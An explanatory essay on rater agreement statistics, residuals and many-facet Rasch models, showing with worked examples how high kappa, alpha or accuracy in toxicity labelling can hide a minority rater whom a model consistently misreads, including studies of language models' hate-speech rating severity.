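# Why high agreement on a criterion can hide who is being misread

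## What agreement and accuracy measure, and what a residual is

Developers train and test many AI systems on human judgements. People judge whether comments are toxic, search results relevant or a chatbot's replies respectful, and a model learns to give the same answers. A paper describing such a system usually reports how often the people agreed with each other and how often the model agreed with them. Both numbers are averages over many people and texts, so both can be high even when the model repeatedly gets particular people wrong in the same direction.

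Suppose five people read the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote" under a news story, and each judges whether it is toxic. Three say yes and two say no, so the majority label, "toxic", goes into the dataset. Later a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, also labels the comment "toxic", which counts as a hit. Its developer repeats this comparison for several thousand comments and publishes the share of hits as the classifier's accuracy. This figure is calculated only from the majority labels, so it doesn't reflect the two people who said no.

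Each of the five is a rater, a person who judges items against a criterion (many papers say "annotator" or "coder"). Here the item is the comment and the criterion is toxicity. Aggregation combines several raters' judgements of an item into one label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that this usually means a majority vote for yes/no questions and an average for ratings on a scale.

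### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label:

$$A_o = \frac{\text{items with matching labels}}{\text{all items}}$$

With more than two raters, researchers take the share of pairs of ratings that match. Some matches happen by chance, and how many depends on the data. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a dataset in which 95 percent of items belong to one category. Two raters who label at random in those proportions will match on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the items. An observed agreement of 90 percent, which looks excellent, is then slightly worse than labeling at random. Collections of online comments can be this unbalanced, because toxic comments are often a small minority.

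Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the luck. If $A_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. To get $A_e$, one multiplies the two raters' rates of using each label and adds up the products. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a ten-item example with two raters, Meg and Owen. Here, 1 will stand for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic".

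| Items | Meg's label | Owen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Meg and Owen match on six of the ten items, so $A_o$ = 0.6. Meg says "toxic" for 2 items and Owen for 4, which gives $A_e$ = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.04 / 0.44, or about 0.09, which means their 60% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

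Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the judgements had nothing to do with the items. For Meg and Owen, $D_o$ is 0.4. $D_e$ is the probability that two judgements drawn without replacement from the pool of all twenty (six 1s and fourteen 0s) differ, which is 2 × 6 × 14 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 0.095. Alpha is attractive because it works with any number of raters, allows for skipped items, and on a rating scale can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a wide one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide, calls alpha and kappa mathematically equivalent for two raters with complete data. The two are close, but they differ slightly for Meg and Owen.

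The difference between kappa and alpha matters a little for anyone interested in individual raters. Owen calls twice as many comments toxic as Meg does. Kappa uses each rater's own rate, so it treats part of the resulting disagreement as expected. Alpha pools the rates, so all of that disagreement lowers the score. On ten items, alpha's correction for small samples happens to cancel this effect. Artstein and Poesio find that the gap between the coefficients is small in practice and shrinks as raters are added. Neither coefficient shows which rater is stricter.

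### What the thresholds were for

By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or more counts as good, and a value between 0.667 and 0.80 allows tentative conclusions. Both numbers come from content analysis, where people code newspaper articles or broadcasts by hand to test hypotheses about them. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) trace the higher threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the reliability of the coding fell below 0.8. The threshold was therefore meant to show that an analyst could look for correlations in the codes. It came with the condition that the disagreement be random noise, and with advice to check the disagreement for structure before relying on the data.

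Computational linguists adopted the cut-offs in the 1990s but mostly dropped the condition attached to them. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff had hedged the lower boundary heavily from the start and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". James, citing other recent work, reports the complaint that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks.

Reidsma and Carletta could measure how much the condition matters because they simulated their data and so knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human error, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They tested it on the remaining 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels (which are all a real project would have) and once against the true labels. When the errors were random, the network did better against the true labels than against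 the corrupted ones, even at very low kappa, because random errors contain no pattern for it to learn.

The result changed when the simulated rater overused one label. The network learned this habit along with the task, and because the test labels shared the habit, measured accuracy could be higher than true accuracy. This happened at kappa values that the field accepts, and even above 0.8 when the real link between the items' features and their labels was weak. The simulation used a single crude kind of bias, whereas real raters mix several kinds of error. Still, when a paper publishes a single agreement or accuracy figure for a whole dataset, such as 0.8, readers can't tell from that figure whether the disagreement is scattered or patterned.

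### One accuracy figure, several comparisons

Agreement between raters is different from a model's agreement with their aggregated label, and both are different from the model's agreement with each rater. People can easily confuse these, for example by reading "raters agreed well and the model is 95 percent accurate" to mean that the model judges as the raters do.

*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes a study in which thirteen radiologists diagnosed 427 images with an alpha of 0.76, within the tolerated range. None of them matched the majority decision on more than 89 percent of the images. A model that always reproduced the majority decision would have 100 percent accuracy and still contradict each radiologist on about 47 images or more. In an emotion recognition study the paper also cites, alpha was 0.44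 and raters on average sided with the majority less than half the time, so a model with a perfect score against the majority label would, on average, disagree with a rater more often than it agreed.

These match rates don't show the direction of disagreement. A radiologist who disagrees with the majority on 47 images might be finding disease that the others missed, missing disease that they found, or doing some of each. Residuals can distinguish these cases.

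### The raw residual

A raw residual is a rater's judgement of an item minus the model's judgement of the same item. For rater $i$ and item $j$,

$$r_{ij} = y_{ij} - m_j$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the rater's judgement and $m_j$ the model's. With yes/no labels coded 1 and 0 it can be +1, 0 or −1. On a five-point scale it runs from −4 to +4, and if the model outputs a probability it takes fractional values. A positive residual means that the rater saw more of the criterion in the item than the model did. If the criterion is "toxic", the model was too lenient by that rater's lights; if it is "respectful", the model was too harsh.

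Suppose a model gives exactly Meg's labels. Her residuals are all zero. Owen's are +1 on items 1, 3 and 6 and −1 on item 9, with a mean of +0.2. We could learn from an accuracy figure for Owen alone that the model matches him on 60 percent of the items. From the signs of his residuals, we also learn that in three of the model's four misses, Owen saw toxicity and the model did not.

A rater is misread if their residuals are larger than chance explains and follow a consistent pattern. Four misses cannot establish that for Owen, since even a fair coin lands heads at least three times in four tosses with probability 5/16. A few hundred items might settle it, but even then Owen might simply be strict about everything, so later analysis uses adjusted residuals, which allow for a rater's general strictness and an item's difficulty. The pattern also doesn't have to show up in the mean. If the model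 underestimates a rater's ratings on jokes about religion and overestimates them on swearing, the rater could have a mean residual of zero and be misread on both.

Some residuals arise because raters are inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of work on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses around 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. A model that had learned a person's views perfectly would still have non-zero residuals on roughly that scale, but they should scatter, unlike those of a misread rater.

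A residual records a mismatch between the model and a rater, but does not show which is right. Calling a rater misread means that the model failed to reproduce that person's judgements, whether or not those judgements are sound. Fleisig and colleagues make a related point about the word "bias". If the mean label counts as the truth, a rater far from the mean is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a comment targets may know more about it than the other raters do, and in that case the mean may reflect the others' prejudice. Agreement does not show who is right either, since, as Artstein and Poesio remark, two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

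### Error to average away, or difference to keep

How to handle a patterned residual depends on what disagreement is taken to be. On the older view, it is error. Every item has one correct label, raters perceive it imperfectly, and aggregation recovers it. Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method, as Xu and Jurgens describe it, assumes one hidden true label per item and estimates those labels together with each rater's error rates. The best argument for this view is that raters do make mistakes. They tire and misread instructions, and some click at random for the money. Averaging over enough people cancels out independent mistakes, whereas a dataset that treats every label as a valid opinion keeps the slips and spam. But the mistakes must be independent, because averaging doesn't remove a leaning that most raters share.

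The rival view is that some disagreement reflects differences worth keeping. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015), an early and much-cited statement of this view, lists seven "myths" of data labelling, beginning with the idea that each item has one correct interpretation. Its evidence came from medical text rather than toxicity data. People judged which relation a sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed on a sentence that plainly presented antibiotics as a treatment for typhus. Answers split on a sentence that mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus, because it only hinted at a treatment. The spread of answers measured how clear the sentence was, and a majority vote would have discarded that information.

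Some of the disagreement was also systematic. Medical experts were far more likely than lay raters to mark a relation that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not state. Whether this is an error depends on whether the task is to report what the sentence says or what is true.

However, Aroyo and Welty removed raters as "low quality" if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other rater. They put the filter's success against spam at over 90 percent. But it would also remove a person with a coherent outlook that nobody else in the pool shares, and a model trained on the remaining labels would be likely to misread that person.

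Later work moved the emphasis from ambiguous sentences to people with different views. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) attributed the loss of disagreement to two habits, hiring too few raters to capture the range of opinion and aggregating with methods, such as majority vote, that enforce consensus. By 2021 this position was called perspectivism, the view that differing judgements on subjective criteria can each be valid and belong in the data and in evaluation. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) credits Basile and colleagues with setting it out in 2021. Cabitza and colleagues then developed it for machine learning in general, including medicine. In their weak version, a project gathers many judgements per item but may still reduce them to one label, while in the strong version it keeps them all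 through training and testing. Residuals require the strong version at least at the testing stage, because calculating them depends on knowing which rater gave which label, not just how many votes each label received.

I think the strongest reason for perspectivism is that aggregation cannot be undone. Anyone who has the individual labels can compute a majority vote later, but nobody can recover the dissenting labels from the vote alone, and in the meantime people treat the majority's opinion as fact. Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that using more raters costs more money and that it is harder to say how good a model is without a single correct label. They also list as an open problem whether and when a model can separate subjectivity from error, and the two camps need each other's methods to work on it.

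Testing still mostly follows the older view that disagreement is noise. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Consensus Trap*, after reviewing 346 papers from 2020 to 2025. Their review is a thematic reading by committed critics of the practice and doesn't count how many papers follow it. Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to perspectivism, relay the observation that most perspectivist papers also score their models against majority or averaged labels.

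## How a high average can contain a badly misread rater

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement from one rater. In a hypothetical example, ten raters each judge the same 200 comments as toxic or not toxic. Nine give identical answers and label 100 comments toxic. The tenth agrees about those 100 but also labels 40 others toxic, all of them about her own community.

Ten people make 45 pairs. The 36 pairs that leave out the tenth rater agree on everything. The 9 pairs that include her agree on 160 of the 200 comments, or 80 percent. Mean pairwise agreement is therefore

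$$A_o = \frac{36 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.8}{45} = 0.96$$

Alpha is high too. Of the 2,000 judgements in the pool, 1,040 are "toxic", so chance would produce a disagreement of about 0.50. The observed disagreement is 0.04, which gives an alpha of about 0.92, well above the conventional cut-off of 0.80.

A model that copies the majority scores 100 percent against the majority label. Its average agreement with the ten raters is 98 percent, because it matches nine of them on every comment and the tenth on 80 percent. It disagrees with the tenth rater on all 40 comments about her community, and each time it is too lenient by her standard. Her raw residual is +1 on each of those comments and 0 on the others, for a mean of +0.20. If the model's misses were equally likely to be too lenient or too harsh, the probability of all 40 being too lenient would be less than one in a trillion.

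Her 80 percent match might not attract attention in a real project, where raters often fail to match even their own earlier answers. She stands out for the direction and subject of her misses. Her disagreement is also realistic. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), raters often differ from the majority when a possibly offensive statement targets their own group.

Now suppose the same 40 dissenting votes come from all ten raters, each of whom is the lone dissenter on four comments. Every comment keeps its vote count, so agreement, alpha and both accuracy figures stay the same. But the model now matches every rater on 98 percent of the comments, and nobody is badly misread. Alpha is unaffected because it depends only on how many raters gave each label to each item, as the formulas in Artstein's *Inter-annotator Agreement* (2017) show. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021),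 in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, make a similar point about datasets that publish the share of votes for each label. Vote shares show which items divided people but not whether the same people dissented each time.

Dropping the tenth rater would raise agreement to 100 percent and alpha to 1. This is tempting, since Munir and colleagues find that projects use low disagreement with other raters as one sign that a person is suited to the work.

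### Why the average barely moves

In a large pool, suppose that a share $q$ of the raters dissents together on a share $d$ of the items, and that everyone agrees on the rest. Two raters drawn at random disagree only if the item is one of the disputed ones and they come from opposite camps. The chance of drawing a dissenter and then a member of the majority is $q(1-q)$, and the reverse order is equally likely, so

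$$\text{pairwise disagreement} = 2q(1-q)d$$

With $q$ = 0.1 and $d$ = 0.2, this is 3.6 percent. The ten-rater example gives 4 percent because a rater can't be paired with herself, which makes mixed pairs slightly more common in a small pool.

When the minority's share $q$ is small, almost every pair consists of two people from the majority, who agree. When the share of disputed items $d$ is small, most items cause no disagreement. Even on the disputed items, at most half of the pairs can disagree, since $2q(1-q)$ peaks at one half. A pool that splits evenly on 10 percent of the items and agrees on the rest still has 95 percent agreement.

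A model that copies the majority is wrong about each dissenter on a share $d$ of the items, regardless of the minority's share $q$ of the raters. Averaged over all raters, its error is only $qd$.

| Raters who dissent ($q$) | Items in dispute ($d$) | Pairwise agreement | Model's average match with raters | Model's match with a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 96.4% | 98% | 80% |
| 2% | 50% | 98.0% | 99% | 50% |
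| 40% | 5% | 97.6% | 98% | 95% |
| 30% | 50% | 79.0% | 85% | 50% |

In the second row, the model does no better than chance for the dissenters, yet the averages are the best in the table. Agreement drops noticeably only in the last row, where neither $q$ nor $d$ is small. The same arithmetic applies to a model judge (a language model that grades text in place of people) if it follows the larger of two groups.

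In an image-labelling simulation in *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), pools that mixed raters with different labelling conventions had the highest agreement when one rater differed from a large, consistent majority, for example five against one. In a pool of six, a single dissenter creates a mismatch in 5 of the 15 pairs of raters, whereas an even split creates a mismatch in 9.

The dissenters' share of the raters, $q$, may be very different from their share of the population. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, most of whom are fairly young. If a project hires few older raters, $q$ will be small and measured agreement on comments about age will be high, no matter how many older people later use the system.

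In real data, disagreement among the other raters also helps hide an outlier. Five people judged computer-generated sentences, and Artstein reports alpha for every subgroup of them. Rater E's pairwise alphas with the others ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, while the others' alphas with each other ranged from 0.70 to 0.80. Alpha was 0.708 for all five and 0.740 without E. A reader who saw only the 0.708 would have no reason to suspect an outlier. Artstein adds that E is not necessarily the worse judge.

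### What three raters per item leave of a minority

In large datasets, each rater usually sees only a fraction of the items. HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, has exactly three raters per post and takes the majority vote, according to Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*. If three raters are drawn at random from a pool in which 10 percent would dissent, at least two of them must be dissenters for the dissenting view to win the vote. The probability of that is

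$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The final label therefore matches the dissenters' view on 2.8 percent of the disputed items. On another 24.3 percent, one dissenter is outvoted two to one. On the remaining 72.9 percent, all three raters come from the majority, so the item looks uncontroversial even to someone who can see every individual label.

Adding raters makes the vote more lopsided. With five per item, the dissenting view wins only 0.9 percent of the disputed items. But a larger panel makes disputes more visible. The chance that at least one dissenter sees a disputed item is 27 percent with three raters, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty.

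Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested how many labels it takes to recover a minority's view. They simulated 150 raters in two groups and 500 items, some of which divided the groups, and gave each item five labels. Majority vote and four standard statistical methods recovered the larger group's opinion well, but they recovered the smaller group's opinion less accurately as the number of divisive items rose. Their method estimates a separate label for each group. When the minority made up 30 percent of the raters, the method needed five labels per item to recover the minority's opinion with 92 percent accuracy. At 10 percent, it would have needed more than fifteen. These conditions are favourable because the simulation assumes that people in a group share one opinion and that the project knows who belongs to which group.

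Two studies also suggest using more than the usual three raters per item. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that a reasonably reliable estimate of polarization between groups needs no more than 20 raters per item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for a statistical test on toxicity data rose from 9 to 20 once the simulation accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

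The 2.8 percent also depends on random assignment, which real projects may not use. Arhin and colleagues found that one person had voted on 5,730 of the HateXplain posts, about 28 percent of the total. The dataset has 253 raters, so that person's views carry far more weight than an equal share would give them.

### Easy items

Most collections contain many items that nobody would argue about. A rater who differs from the majority on all 50 contested comments in a set of 1,000 can still agree with it on 95 percent of the set. If the developers add another 1,000 harmless comments about recipes and the weather, her agreement rises to 97.5 percent, although no one has changed a rating.

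Such padding is common in toxicity data. Arhin and colleagues count 93 percent of the 1.8 million comments in the widely used Jigsaw dataset as non-toxic, so a program that labeled every comment non-toxic would be 93 percent accurate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns of the same effect in safety evaluations.

Chance correction would give such a program a kappa of 0, but it can still miss poor agreement on hard items when they are mixed with easy ones. Artstein describes four raters who scored a computer character's replies for coherence from 1 to 5, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097, hardly better than chance, on deliberate evasions, which made up about half the data. The overall figure was high because the raters could tell that answers were generally more coherent than evasions, even though they could not reliably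 judge which evasions were more coherent than others. In toxicity data, a similar contrast between obvious abuse and small talk could hide near-random agreement on the comments in between.

### Rare labels and kappa

The label imbalance that inflates percent agreement can lower kappa. Suppose the rater who differs from the majority on 50 of 1,000 comments calls all 50 toxic, and the majority calls none of them toxic. If the majority calls 500 of the 1,000 toxic, her kappa with the majority label is 0.90. If it calls only 20 toxic, her kappa is 0.43, with the same 50 disagreements. Kappa drops because its chance correction discounts most of the agreement when one label dominates.

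Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates it with sets of 100 items. In two of the sets, the raters agree on 85 items, but kappa is 0.70 when those agreements are 40 yeses and 45 noes, and 0.32 when they are 80 yeses and 5 noes. In a third set, the raters agree on 90 items, all yeses. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater saying yes to five, and kappa is −0.05.

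Feinstein and Cicchetti found a second paradox, which matters more for misread raters. Kappa can rise when disagreement becomes one-sided. In each of two tables from Shankar and Bangdiwala, the raters agree on 40 yeses and 20 noes and disagree on the other 40 items. Kappa is 0.17 when the disagreements split evenly, 20 each way, and 0.24 when 35 go one way and 5 the other.

The base-rate effect also occurs in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, analysed two vets' judgements of whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost every eye passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

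Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of items that both raters marked "yes", divided by the total number of yeses the two gave. The vets' agreement was 94 percent on "yes" and 22 percent on "no". For the rater in the example with 20 toxic comments, it is 97 percent on "not toxic" and 44 percent on "toxic", which at least shows which label to examine. Another precaution is to print raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for language models that judge safety.

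The closest real counterpart to the tenth rater comes from Prabhakaran and colleagues, who calculated each rater's kappa with the majority label in several datasets. In one, 82 people had marked the emotions in short texts, and for "disgust" 27 of them had a kappa below 0.3. For "joy", the majority label matched most raters about equally well. The contrast suggests that a majority vote can fail to reflect the judgments of a third of the raters. But disgust was probably much the rarer label, and if so, some of the low kappas reflect its low base rate. Some raters may also have been careless. In a separate sentiment dataset, white raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black raters 0.37. The gap is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group.

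### Low agreement with nobody consistently misread

Agreement can be low even when a model misreads no one. Suppose ten raters share the same view of all 200 comments, half of which they consider toxic, but each accidentally mislabels a random 20 percent. Two raters agree when both are right or both slip, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the comments. Alpha is about 0.36, low enough that most projects would reject the data.

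A model that had learned the shared view would match each rater on about 80 percent of the comments, the same share as for the tenth rater in the first example. But here each rater has about 20 residuals of +1 and 20 of −1, which average near zero and don't cluster on any subject. The shared view is also easy to recover, since a majority vote among nine such raters gets it right 98 percent of the time.

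The neural network in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation could ignore this kind of random noise. Artstein objects that they used synthetic errors, so they showed only that learning can succeed despite low agreement in theory. Real disagreement is likely to mix accidents with differences of opinion, and *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* notes that most reliability measures do not distinguish the two.

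Some agreement figures also fall because more people take part. When Arhin and colleagues relabelled 100 HateXplain posts themselves, two raters agreed on 81 percent of the posts, but all five agreed on only 56 percent. So neither an alpha of 0.36 nor one of 0.92 is enough to establish whether a model misreads somebody.

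## Separating a strict rater, a careless rater and a misread rater

Suppose an AI model labels 200 comments as toxic or not toxic and matches each of four raters on 160 of them. Its accuracy is 80 percent for each, but the causes of the 40 misses differ from rater to rater.

| Rater | Raw residuals on the 40 misses | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | All +1, on borderline comments about every subject | She is strict |
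| Ben | 20 of +1 and 20 of −1, some on comments that nobody else finds difficult | He clicks carelessly |
| Chloe | All +1, nearly all on comments about her religion | The AI model misreads her |
| Dev | 22 of +1 and 18 of −1, on borderline comments | Partly bad luck: over thousands of comments the match would be 84 percent |

The causes need different remedies. If the AI model outputs a probability, its developer can lower the cut-off for "toxic" and remove most of Ana's misses. No single cut-off would help Chloe, because a lower one would also flag comments on other subjects that she considers harmless. In real data, unlike in this table, raters usually see different comments, so someone who flags a lot may be strict or may have been given more toxic comments.

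### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners faced this problem long before AI developers did. An essay's mark depends on the essay itself, the criterion it is marked on, and how harsh the examiner is. John Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, published in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's model of test answers, has a separate term for each of these influences.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to online comments. Their Measuring Hate Speech corpus has about 50,000 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and 11,143 raters. Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for killing a whole group, and a higher number always meant a more hateful answer. The model describes the odds that rater $j$, answering question $i$ about comment $n$, picks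 answer $k$ rather than the next lower one:

$$\ln\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_n$ is the comment's score, meaning how hateful it is once the other terms have taken their share.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the question. Few comments call for genocide and many are insulting, so the genocide question has a higher difficulty.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity.
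- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for answer $k$, for example the extra push needed to go from "agree" to "strongly agree".

"Severity" can mislead here, because a rater with high severity flags less than others do. A severe examiner gives low marks, and on this questionnaire a low mark means "not hateful". Ana, who flags a lot, would therefore have low severity. All four terms are measured in logits, and a difference of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

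The calculation can distinguish a strict rater from one who received a nasty batch of comments only if raters' batches overlap. Kennedy and colleagues gave each rater 26 comments, six from a shared reference set and 20 others, so that chains of shared comments linked all the raters.

The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, uses the severity term to compare eighteen trained examiners who marked essays in a German test. The harshest and the most lenient were 4.64 logits apart, or about 1.2 points on a four-level scale. The two harshest examiners gave identical marks to 60 percent of the essays they shared, a respectable figure that arose because both marked low. Another pair agreed on only 2 of 20 essays, but one of them gave the higher mark on 17, so much of their disagreement was a difference in severity.

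### Expected ratings and adjusted residuals

Once a computer has estimated the four terms, the model predicts how often each rater should give each answer. Write $\eta$ for $\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j$. Each step up the scale multiplies the odds by $e^{\eta - \tau_k}$, so the probability of answer $k$ is proportional to the product of all the steps up to $k$. The expected rating $e$ and its variance $w$ follow:

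$$e = \sum_k k\,p_k \qquad w = \sum_k (k-e)^2\,p_k$$

For example, a question might have the answers "no" (0), "unclear" (1) and "yes" (2), thresholds of −1 and +1, and a difficulty of 0. If a comment has a score of 1 and the rater has severity 0, the log-odds of "unclear" over "no" are 1 + 1 = 2, and the log-odds of "yes" over "unclear" are 1 − 1 = 0. The probabilities of "no", "unclear" and "yes" are 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, so the expected rating is 1.40. For a rater with severity 2, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the expected rating is 0.60.

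Dividing the gap between the actual rating $x$ and the expected one by its standard deviation gives the standardized residual:

$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

If both raters answer "no", $z$ is −2.3 for the first and −1.0 for the second. By convention, a value beyond 2 in either direction is unexpected, so the "no" is unexpected only from the first rater.

These residuals compare a rater with the Rasch model's prediction, not with the AI model under test. To link the two, one can enter the AI model as one more rater, with its own severity and its own expected ratings. If $y$ is the rater's judgement and $m$ the AI model's, the adjusted residual is

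$$a = (y - m) - (e_y - e_m)$$

Suppose the AI model has severity 0 and answers "yes" to the comment above, while the rater with severity 2 answers "unclear". The raw residual is −1. Their severities alone predict a gap of about −0.8, so the adjusted residual is about −0.2.

Like averaging, this adjustment cannot reveal a leaning that most raters share, because the leaning goes into the comment's score and leaves no residual.

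### Infit and outfit

Two statistics summarize how erratic a rater is over $N$ ratings:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w} = \frac{\sum (x-e)^2}{\sum w}$$

Both should be close to 1, because $w$ is defined as the average of $(x-e)^2$ when the model holds. A value of 1.2 means 20 percent more noise than the model predicts (Wright and Masters, 1990, *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*). Values well below 1 mean the ratings are too predictable, for instance because the rater keeps to the middle of the scale.

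A rare slip raises outfit much more than infit. Suppose a rater gives 100 yes/no ratings and, in one of them, flags a harmless comment that they had only a 2 percent chance of flagging. That rating has a $z^2$ of 49 and lifts outfit from 1 to about 1.5. If $w$ averages 0.15 over the other ratings, infit rises only to about 1.06. Infit is therefore the better guide to a lasting habit. Linacre suggested accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer limits of roughly 0.7 and 1.3.

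The harshest of the German examiners was strict but consistent, with an infit of 0.93. Another examiner was less consistent, with an infit of 1.30, but would have looked like the better marker on severity alone because their severity was nearly average.

However, we cannot tell Ben from Chloe by their poor fit, because both statistics square the residuals, which removes their direction, and add them up over all subjects. In *Diagnosing Misfit*, Linacre's software manual lists carelessness, rushing and guessing among the possible causes of noisy answers, but also special knowledge and a "qualitatively different person". Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, along with other quality checks, to remove raters from their corpus. They had good reason to value a rater's consistency over agreement between raters, since people with different severities should give different answers. But a person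 who is consistent in a way that the four terms cannot express will look inconsistent, and the filter may remove her, much as Aroyo and Welty's could.

### When severity depends on the subject

To find Chloe, one has to let a rater's severity vary with the kind of item. Psychometricians call such variation differential rater functioning, and they measure it with one more term:

$$\ln\frac{p_{nijkm}}{p_{nij(k-1)m}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k - \beta_{jm}$$

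Here $m$ is a category of comment, such as comments about Muslims, and $\beta_{jm}$ is the change in rater $j$'s severity on that category. If $\beta_{jm}$ is zero for every category, the rater is equally strict on all of them. A cruder approach is to fit a separate model to each category. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) did this for comments about eight social groups, which gave each rater eight scores.

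Among the German examiners, 10 of the 54 combinations of examiner and marking criterion showed a marked shift in severity, compared with the two or three expected by chance. A check for different treatment of men's and women's essays found no evidence of it.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such shifts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They compared 4,276 Black and white raters who had judged both comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For the typical Black rater, the odds of giving a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black, and for the typical white rater they were 0.97 times as high. Krippendorff's alpha was about the same in both groups, so it did not reveal this difference. The method could confirm a shift for only a few individual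 raters. Most raters' individual terms were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which isn't surprising when each person had judged 26 comments in all.

An AI model can label far more comments than a human rater, so its shifts are easier to measure. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) put the ten questions to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rated a set of 70 comments, each of which more than 200 people had rated, and a larger set of 5,990. Sachdeva and Boudol held the comment scores and question difficulties at the values from the human ratings, so the models' severities were on the human scale.

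All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. Their severities ran from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3, so Llama's odds of moving up to a more hateful rating were about 3.6 times those of a rater with a severity of zero. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general capability index), so newer models may be closer to the human median.

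A single correction for severity would remove that gap but leave the differences between subjects. Of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group, 82 had a statistically significant shift. Chance would produce only about 13, even at a 10 percent significance level. All nine models had a lower threshold for calling comments about Muslims hateful than their general severity predicted. The threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people. A person whose judgements follow the human scores would therefore tend to have positive adjusted residuals on comments about gay people and negative ones on comments about Muslims, and the two could cancel out in her average.

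The shifts also depended on the question. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more freely than expected but read the extreme questions narrowly. For example, about 65 percent of people called a comment telling an immigrant, with profanity, to learn the language dehumanizing, but only 22 percent of the models' answers did. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less ready to rate comments as hateful.

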